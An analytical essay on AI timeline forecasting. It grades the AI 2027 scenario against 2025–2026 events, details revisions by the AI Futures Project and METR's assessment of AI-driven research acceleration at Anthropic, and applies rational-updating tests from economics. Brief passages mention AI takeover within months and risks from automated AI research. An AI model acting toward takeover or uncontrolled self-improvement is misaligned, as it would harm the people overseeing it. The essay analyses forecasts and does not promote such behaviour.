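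The other miss was on security. In the scenario, OpenBrain is by then secure against professional criminal groups and disloyal employees. The authors judged that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't reached that level, because neither was yet secure against current AI agents.

The pace multiplier doesn't include any of these verdicts. The incorrect prediction about China could still affect timing, because in the scenario the race with China is one reason OpenBrain automates its research so quickly.

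### Outside gradings

The most favourable outside verdict came in October 2025, when *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the scenario's predictions for August had come true about a month late. In the scenario, AI scores 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% at the end of September, and a system built on GPT-5 scored 70% a few days later.

Commenters drew a less flattering conclusion from nearly the same results. August was only about four months after publication, so a month's delay meant that progress was 20% to 25% slower. The post's author accepted the arithmetic and calculated that, at that rate, the scenario's January 2027 events would happen around June. Another commenter noted that SWE-bench scores had risen by 12 points in six months instead of 15 in five, which is a third slower per month. The same commenter objected that the OSWorld scores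 came from a corrected version of the test, on which some models do much better than on the original and others do worse.

Forecasters from FutureSearch had contributed the latest dates to the original timelines research. Their *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) found that only Anthropic was clearly concentrating on coding agents to speed up its own research, while OpenAI was moving towards consumer products. They counted this as light evidence for a slower path. Six months later, their *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reported an "unnerving number of parallels" with the scenario and moved the forecast for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031.

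The best of those parallels is about hacking. In the story, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that this ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Other parallels are looser. In the story, some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or influence. FutureSearch compared this with the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. FutureSearch admitted that it is hard to measure a story's accuracy and that a search for matches will always find some. It also recorded a mismatch, the near absence of China.

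*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) reduces that risk by listing 53 predictions and giving each a status. In April 2026, it rated 14 as confirmed, three as ahead, ten as on track and four as behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and nine weren't yet testable. The project's author, who has no connection with the scenario's team, said that having 27 out of 53 confirmed, ahead or on track was broadly in line with the 65% pace. The two figures aren't comparable, because one is a share of predictions and the other is a speed. Excluding the emerging and untestable predictions would raise the share to 27 out of 31, or 87%, without changing the pace.

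The tracker found that predictions about security and government involvement were coming true early, while most predictions about AI abilities were late. AI 2027 predicted Mythos-scale hacking from a model in early 2027, about a year after it happened. A single multiplier doesn't describe the scenario's pace well if some parts arrive early and others late.

### Can one multiplier reach 2027?

The forecasters had expected reality to move more slowly than their scenario, so a pace of 65% is a better result than it sounds. One reason they expected this is that the scenario has each step take its most likely time. A step can finish only a little sooner than that but can take far longer, so a chain of steps tends to finish late.

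The authors' medians are a better standard. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. Lifland's median in April 2025 was 2030, about 63 months after publication, which corresponds to a constant pace of about 37% of the scenario's speed. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028, or about 59%. Progress at 65% was faster than either median implied, but they weren't necessarily too cautious, since they may have expected most of the delay after 2025.

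A constant multiplier also assumes that the scenario gets the relative timing of events right and is wrong only about the overall speed. But the scenario becomes more radical as it goes on. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* noted that its predictions for 2025 were modest and that even a committed sceptic would probably not have expected a much larger error. Another commenter had few objections to the events before early 2027, when AI research in the story no longer needs people. If that step is much harder than the story assumes, the takeoff could be decades late even if everything before it was on time. If AI speeds up research sooner than expected, the pace will increase and the dates calculated with the multiplier will be too late.

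Second Thoughts went further and argued that people who expect an explosive takeoff and people who expect a slower, messier process make much the same predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland disagreed. He expected useful evidence before then, but worried that it might not be obvious enough to change people's minds. In the February grading, he and Kokotajlo had guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

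## The AI 2027 authors in 2026: dates move earlier

By November 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. The AI Futures Project had moved its dates earlier in April, August and November that year.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC median before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
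| AC median, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| AC median, August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| SAR, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the updates, published his own forecast for the first time in August. The November row uses a harder milestone, SAR, than the other rows, so anyone who expects a SAR in 2027 must also expect an Automated Coder (AC) by then. Lifland's AC median therefore moved at least two years earlier in less than three months.

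### April: a faster trend and one impressive model

AI Futures Project listed four main reasons for the April revision. The team switched to METR's revised task suite, version 1.1, and added results for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon currently takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

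By a rough calculation, about three-quarters of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast comes from the faster measured trend and a quarter from his impression of Opus 4.6. METR's 80% horizon stood at about 1.5 hours that April, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, so a three-year horizon was 12 doublings away. Twelve doublings take 66 months at his old rate and 48 at his new one. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. The calculation assumes steady doublings, while Kokotajlo's model has accelerating growth, which makes both effects smaller.

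Lifland's forecast supports the same conclusion. His median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, even though the team reported no change in the horizon he thought an AC would need.

Opus 4.6 still affected Kokotajlo's forecast in two ways, as a point on METR's trend and as a reason to lower the horizon he thinks an AC needs. This isn't necessarily double counting, because how fast horizons grow is a separate question from how long a horizon an AC needs. But while outsiders can check the trend against METR's data, they can't check whether an impressive model justifies cutting the required horizon by two-thirds.

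The team also mentioned weaker evidence, including that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached an annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. In addition, some company researchers whom the team respects kept predicting, publicly and in private, that AI research would be automated sooner than the team expected. The team reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some researchers expecting one must count slightly in favour. The logic is sound, but a few researchers would probably expect an AC soon in any year, and the team gave their opinions little weight.

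The TED-AI medians moved about a year and a half earlier as well. That put Kokotajlo's at about mid-2029 and Lifland's at about mid-2033.

### August: coding uplift and revenue

In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. They had mainly changed their method. The AI Futures Model had previously used METR's time horizon to set how capable an AI must be to count as an AC. They added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue, because the horizon an AC needs and the acceleration of the trend are both very uncertain.

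The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmark results into one number. The leading company's annualized revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. The authors extended that relationship and guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an AC. They gave this method less weight than the uplift method because the revenue that corresponds to an AC is less clear than the uplift. The method also leaves out other influences on revenue, such as profit margins and the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers.

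A change in which company leads can also distort the trend. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rises, the combined growth rate rises even if neither company grows faster than before.

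#### The three-parameter extrapolation

The authors' favourite method assumes that the part of coding uplift above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is $u_0$ today, an AC corresponds to an uplift of $u_{AC}$, and the part above 1 doubles every $D$ months, the waiting time is

$$t = D\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The part of the uplift above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028.

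The inputs are uncertain, so it helps to change them one at a time.

| Input changed | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.5 | October 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |

The formula is not very sensitive to moderate errors in today's uplift, because halving the part of the uplift above 1 adds only one doubling. An error in the doubling time affects all four doublings.

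The evidence for the doubling time came mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened the estimate to about three and a half months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was ahead of the company's long-term trend. They argued that staff probably exaggerate the uplift, but that this shouldn't affect the growth rate unless the exaggeration had grown.

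That argument works only for some kinds of exaggeration. If staff overstate the whole multiplier by a quarter each time, the true figures are 1 and 3.2. The starting uplift is then zero, so a doubling time can't be calculated. This is a reason to prefer Kokotajlo's longer estimate, although he chose it partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

Kokotajlo's published median was November 2027, six months before the simple formula's date. The full model gives an earlier date because AI speeds up its own development and the doubling time shrinks as an AC gets closer. He also subtracted one month to reflect the pace of *AI 2027*. He was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident.

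The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all set the same quantity inside the same model and so share its assumptions about computing power, research staff and the effect of automation. The authors also admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple formula's output before he set his uplift inputs.

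#### A forecast with a condition

From August, all the team's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the team's technical notes implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, but some authors assumed there would be none. An author who stopped allowing for delays would give an earlier date without any new evidence about AI. The update doesn't separate this effect from the rest of the revision.

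The condition became important on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the report that did most to change the team's forecast. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

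METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

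Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's benchmarks were also running out of hard questions, which made recent progress more difficult to measure.

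The shape of the AECI curve matters as much as its average slope. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the scores quite well. A forecaster who extrapolates this version would expect slower progress from here than the average slope implies, since the jump may not happen again.

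#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

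Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. If progress is $p$ times as fast as before and AI causes a share $s$ of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up is roughly $1 + s(p-1)$. Using the AECI estimate of $p = 1.9$ and a share of $s = 80\%$, this gives 1.72. METR's other figures give very different speed-ups.

| Pace of progress | Speed-up if AI causes 80% of the increase | Speed-up if AI causes half |
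|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (a low figure that wouldn't surprise METR) | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models included) | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (AECI) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 (a high figure that wouldn't surprise METR) | 2.6 | 2 |

#### The redactions

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic's stated aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that readers have to rely on METR's judgment more than they should.

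METR's independence is therefore important. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to sell shares might want to show fast progress, but it is unlikely to want to seem to be losing control of its technology, so its incentives don't clearly favour either conclusion.

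In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### November: the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all"

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts in *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it reaches superintelligence. The authors gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given a SAR only a 50% chance before 2029. The authors warned that the modelling might contain errors, since they considered the subject urgent and wanted to publish quickly. They used the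 new dates to argue for an industry-wide pause.

With a speed-up of 1.7 from AI, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. In August, however, the authors had judged overall progress 10% to 30% slower than in the scenario.

They forecast the SAR in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
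| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

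The straight-line method is the most cautious about feedback, because it assumes automation won't speed up progress any further. It still gives 2027, which shows how much of the revision comes from the recent rate of progress alone. But most of these methods depend on information from Anthropic, including reports by its staff, its graph of automated work and METR's study of the company. If Anthropic's recent rate of progress is temporary, several of the forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

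#### Filtering the model's simulations

The February 2027 date came from the existing model. Each simulation draws its settings at random from an author's distributions and produces a complete path of AI progress, including how much AI was speeding up progress in November 2026. The authors kept only the simulations in which that figure matched METR's, then took the median SAR date from those.

They also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the SAR later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in a typical simulation that reaches 1.7.

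Filtering is the correct way to learn from an observation if the model is basically right. Here the observation itself casts doubt on that, since even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7. Suppose a reader initially thinks the model has an 80% chance of being right, and that if it is wrong, a speed-up this large had a 20% chance. After seeing it, the reader should give the model

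$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.04}{0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 44\%$$

The surviving simulations are also unusual. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR found that AI couldn't yet contribute autonomously to the most important parts of training, which doesn't contradict this but makes it seem less likely.

METR's estimate of 1.7 could also be too high. A forecaster who had good reasons to expect a much smaller speed-up should usually settle somewhere between that expectation and METR's uncertain estimate. Requiring the simulations to match 1.7 treats the estimate as exact.

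The authors knew that the model had failed. They considered changes to its settings and structure but reached no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. The simple extrapolations, which mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, therefore support their forecast better than the February 2027 date does.

### What a doubled pace would imply

The day after METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working if AI alone had doubled the pace. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material.

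AI gets more capable through more training compute and better algorithms. Training compute hasn't grown faster than before, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If they contributed a share $a$ of past progress, they now have to improve $1 + 1/a$ times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. That is three times as fast if they contributed half, or two and a half times if they contributed two-thirds. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

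Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast, labour has to be four to nine times as productive. After some months at this pace, researchers will have used up the easier ideas, and labour will have to be more productive still. Cotra roughly estimated that each researcher would have to do ten days of work in one, a factor of 10, and Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about 12.

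Other estimates of uplift are much lower. Kwa inferred a figure above 2 from the amount of code Anthropic merged in the second quarter. Technical workers in METR's spring survey reported a median speed-up of 3 and forecast that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. Greenblatt had written in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold speed-up of all staff activities was very unlikely, and that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe in one.

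In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) made a strong update towards earlier automation of research, but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. An explosion requires better AI to supply more research labour, that labour to increase total research effort, and that effort to produce better AI. METR's findings suggest that better AI supplies far more labour than he had thought.

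They are much weaker evidence about whether extra labour will keep helping without more computing power. A doubled pace counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but it is compatible with Davidson's preferred view, in which computing power eventually limits progress to several times today's speed. He remained less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project.

### Tadepalli's objections

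Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he changed his position on 22 November in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026).

Tadepalli's most important technical objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but not the possibility that Anthropic ran many more experiments. He considered this extremely likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive should want to give them more computing power. Using a model by Greenblatt, he calculated that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helped no more than before.

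In Cotra's model, doubling the computing power for experiments would halve the labour uplift needed, from 4–9 to 2–4.5. But Tadepalli had no direct evidence of how much Anthropic's experimental compute had grown. METR saw more of the relevant data and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although readers can't check its reasons.

#### Is a sevenfold uplift plausible?

The uplift of 12 that Cotra cited came from informal Slack polls that employees answered with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli had used a more cautious figure of 7 in his explainer. He calculated that, if this figure were right, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its best AI models. The 98% assumes that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so researchers who work seven times as fast produce as much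 as 49 times as many people at normal speed. Tadepalli doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

OpenAI had asked its researchers almost the same question. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. He expected the true effect at Anthropic to be larger, but not much larger.

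The comparison is imperfect because it involves a different company and leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave. But GPT-5.2 came out in late 2025, shortly after METR's baseline period ended, so the question measures roughly the right change. Respondents also have to consider what they would give up, which probably makes their answers more careful than those in an emoji poll.

Tadepalli's figures still don't explain METR's central estimate of 1.9. Combining his 1.24 from experiments with about 1.11 from labour gives roughly 1.38, which is close to the 1.4 METR found when it included other developers' models. His account can explain 1.9 only if AI helps more than OpenAI's survey suggests, experimental compute more than doubled relative to its trend, or AECI overstates the acceleration.

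Cotra derived the estimate of 10 from the pace of progress and used the Slack polls only as a cross-check. If the polls are worthless, the estimate loses some support, but the measured pace still needs an explanation. Davidson argued that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should conclude that research effort produces more progress than they thought, unless hiring or experimental compute also grew much faster, which is the exception Tadepalli's argument depends on.

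#### From AI researcher to expert at everything

Tadepalli also objected that evidence about automating AI research doesn't show how soon AI will match experts in every other field. Sceptics of early superintelligence often expect the difficulty to come after AI research is automated, for example in collecting data in other fields. METR's assessment covered well-specified tasks and didn't address this.

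The November forecast depends heavily on TED-AI arriving soon after a SAR. If TED-AI doesn't come before a SAR, an author who gives TED-AI a 65% chance before 2028 must also think that, if a SAR arrives by then, TED-AI has at least a 65% chance of following before the same deadline. For the author at 35%, the minimum is 35%. Tadepalli's objection therefore weakens the TED-AI forecast much more than the SAR forecast. He found the objection plausible but said he hadn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

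His evidence from Google DeepMind is less convincing. The company's new Gemini models had caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on public benchmarks, which Tadepalli took as a sign that better internal AI isn't yet decisive. He conceded that DeepMind was probably still behind internally. The AECI acceleration is also clearest when unreleased models are included, so it may not show up in comparisons of public models.

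### Overreaction or overdue revision?

Tadepalli called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". People had reacted intensely to METR's assessment, and some posted that it made them feel physically ill. OpenAI's survey and DeepMind's results address the same question and suggest that AI has a smaller effect. If one company's internal data can move a forecast two years earlier, contrary data from its two main competitors should move it at least somewhat later.

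Zvi Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting and others were correcting old mistakes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he found the METR result unsurprising and changed his own views only slightly. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

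Some evidence supports the charge of lateness. In October, Todd found that only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and only slightly. Events they predicted within six months had generally taken six to 18 months. Forecasters who largely ignored the companies' statements about their internal progress therefore discarded useful evidence.

But there were good reasons to wait for an outside assessment. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. The AI Futures Project's August forecast also came out before the Opus 5.5 estimate. The team could have moved its dates in late September, but only about six weeks sooner than it did.

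On 18 November, Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. His probabilities therefore differ moderately from the AI Futures Project's. He also warned against plans that work only if the decisive events happen in 2027, because small differences in how quickly an exponential accelerates can greatly change the date.

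Several other commentators also moved their forecasts earlier that November. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within six to 12 months. Many of that month's revisions responded to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond what METR found.

The AI Futures Project invited corrections to its November update, but by early December it seems to have published neither a correction nor a newer forecast. Some commentary had become more cautious. On 12 November, Davidson wrote that the doubled pace "rules out" strong claims by economists that computing power will hold AI research back. Six days later, he wrote only that it "counts against" the most extreme version of those claims. He added that the conclusions depend on taking METR's report at face value, and that Anthropic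 had redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

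## Did the revisions follow the evidence or overreact?

Between February 2025 and November 2026, Kokotajlo moved his dates later four times and then earlier three times. A good forecaster changes direction when the evidence does, so this reversal may be justified even though it looks erratic. Economists have tests for distinguishing erratic revisions from justified ones, based on a rule about how probabilities should change.

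### The martingale principle

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If she expects next month's news to leave her at 45% on average, she already has a reason to say 45% today. Her probability for a fixed event should therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later:

$$p_t = E[p_{t+1} \mid \text{everything known at time } t]$$

Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. The rule restricts only the average change, so the direction of the next change can still be easy to guess. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of someone who is about to open the newspaper and is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election. Their probability will almost certainly rise to 100%, but the 1% chance of losing 99 points exactly offsets the 99% chance of gaining one.

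The mean of a distribution over dates follows the same rule, but the median doesn't have to, and most of the groups publish medians. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment from the start of 2026 to the end of 2030. Her median is mid-2028. If 2026 passes without AGI, four equally likely years remain, and her median moves half a year later, to the start of 2029. At the start of 2026, she would already have given this shift an 80% chance.

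In that symmetrical case the possible moves average zero, because a 20% chance of AGI in 2026 offsets the moves to later dates. Real timelines have a long tail of late dates, so the moves in the median don't cancel. The invented forecaster with ten equally likely dates, three of them in 2028, had a median of 2030 and a mean of 2039. By the end of 2028 there is a 30% chance that the milestone has arrived and a 70% chance that her median has jumped to 2035. Those two results average about 2033, three years later than today's median, so she can expect her median to move later even if she makes no mistakes. The same calculation for the mean gives 2039 again.

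As time passes without the predicted AI arriving, a forecaster's median date moves later even if he learns nothing else. How far it moves depends on how much probability he gave to distant dates. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published percentiles for the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC). Kokotajlo gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, while Lifland's equivalent dates were June 2027 and October 2070. If each man's 10% date passes without an AC and he learns nothing else, a smooth curve through his figures puts Kokotajlo's median about two months later and Lifland's six months to a year later. Waiting can therefore explain small delays, but not most of Kokotajlo's move of about three and a half years during 2025, unless he had thought AGI quite likely to arrive that year.

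### The movement test

A forecaster who is learning should also become more certain on average. When a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty about when an AC will arrive, the AI Futures Project answered that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up". It added that the uncertainty could easily grow if the dates moved later, because the forecast would then cover more years.

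Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, made this idea into a test. It needs no judgment about what any piece of evidence was worth. They measure uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty, and they measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in $p$. For a rational forecaster the two must match on average:

$$E\left[\sum_{t}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = E\left[p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

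The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals $(2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1})$. The forecaster already knows the first factor, and the second averages zero under the martingale principle, so the product averages zero too. If movement keeps exceeding the fall in uncertainty, her probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%.

Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 30% to 45%, then 20%, then 60%. The movement is $0.15^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.40^2 = 0.245$. Her uncertainty rose by 0.03, from $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ to $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, so the excess movement is $0.245 + 0.03 = 0.275$.

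That is suspicious, but one series proves very little, because the equation holds only on average and a rational forecaster can be unlucky with the order in which news arrives. For a forecast that starts at 30%, Augenblick and Rabin's formula would reject rationality at the usual 5% level only if total movement exceeded about 2.5, ten times the amount here, though they believe the true threshold is lower. For collections of forecasts, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, or about a dozen series like this one. A single series can't prove that someone moves too *little*, either. If a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, an observer's confidence should rise slightly each day without one, and a forecaster who hardly moves may be in a situation like that.

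Ryan Greenblatt is one of the few AGI forecasters who have published repeated probabilities for a fixed date. His probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 went from about 25% to 15% after GPT-5, then to a little under 30%. His movement was about 0.03 and his uncertainty rose by about 0.02, so his excess movement was about 0.05, which is indistinguishable from ordinary bad luck.

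Medians are harder to test because a median gives a probability for only one date, and that probability is always 50%. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's AC median was late 2029. By August, his probability of AC by that date had risen to roughly 88%. The movement is $0.38^2$, or 0.144, and uncertainty fell by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.106. The two are equal for any step that starts at 50%, because their difference is proportional to $2p_t - 1$, which is then zero. The test therefore can't show whether he overreacted in that step.

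A series of mean dates also can't show whether a forecaster overreacted. Augenblick and Rabin proved that any such series could be likely for a rational forecaster under some data-generating process, because nothing limits how far a date can move. The revisions can be judged against the variance, since a rational forecaster's squared changes in the mean should on average equal the fall in variance. That comparison requires the full distribution at each revision.

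"Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" examines predictions by more than three thousand people about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people who moved a lot on one question also tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed almost no excess movement once rapid fluctuations were removed. Some overreaction is therefore normal among individual forecasters, and it would be surprising if people who forecast AGI were free of it.

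### Comparing errors with revisions

Economists more often check whether a revision predicts the error that remains after it. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, introduced the method for forecasts of the economy. If $F_t$ is the forecast after the revision and $F_{t-1}$ the forecast before it, the regression is

$$\text{outcome} - F_t = \alpha + \beta\,(F_t - F_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t$$

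A positive $\beta$ means forecasters tend to underreact, revising in the right direction but not far enough, and a negative $\beta$ means they tend to overreact.

In two cases where the outcome is now known, AI forecasters erred in opposite directions. In 2022 Lifland moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033, and AI reached that level in 2025. He underreacted, since he moved the date 14 years earlier and it was still eight years too late. The survey that Epoch AI graded shows a mild overreaction. The median FrontierMath forecast rose from about 28% among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 to about 45% among those who answered afterwards, and the result was 40.7%. However, these were different people, and two cases are too few to show whether AI forecasters usually underreact or overreact.

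The method doesn't work for AGI because AGI hasn't arrived, so forecast errors can't be calculated. Even when it does arrive, there will be only one outcome, shared by every forecaster, so their errors won't be independent. Using only milestones that AI has already reached would bias the result, because those are the ones that came early.

A forecaster's verdict on his own predictions can change within months when the outcome is still unknown. In the August 2026 update with Kokotajlo and Halstead, Lifland wrote that his April 2025 median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked more accurate than his model's date of December 2028. By November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, which makes the model's date look better again.

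In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that individual economic forecasters typically overreact to news while the average forecast underreacts. Both can happen because news reaches people unevenly. Those who see it may revise too far, but the average also includes people who haven't seen it and don't revise at all. Similarly, about a quarter of participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel moved by more than one level on the impact scale, while the experts' average rose by only 0.2. But some of those individual moves may just have been careless answers.

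Whether forecasters overreact may depend as much on the strength of the evidence as on who is forecasting. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise their forecasts too much after an impressive demonstration and too little after several years of benchmark results that exceed their predictions.

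### Carlsmith's argument about predictable updating

Carlsmith's argument is about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but it also applies to timelines. He noticed that people became much more worried when they tried a new model such as GPT-4, even if they had expected AI to get about that good. He thought their gut feelings hadn't accounted for the progress they explicitly expected.

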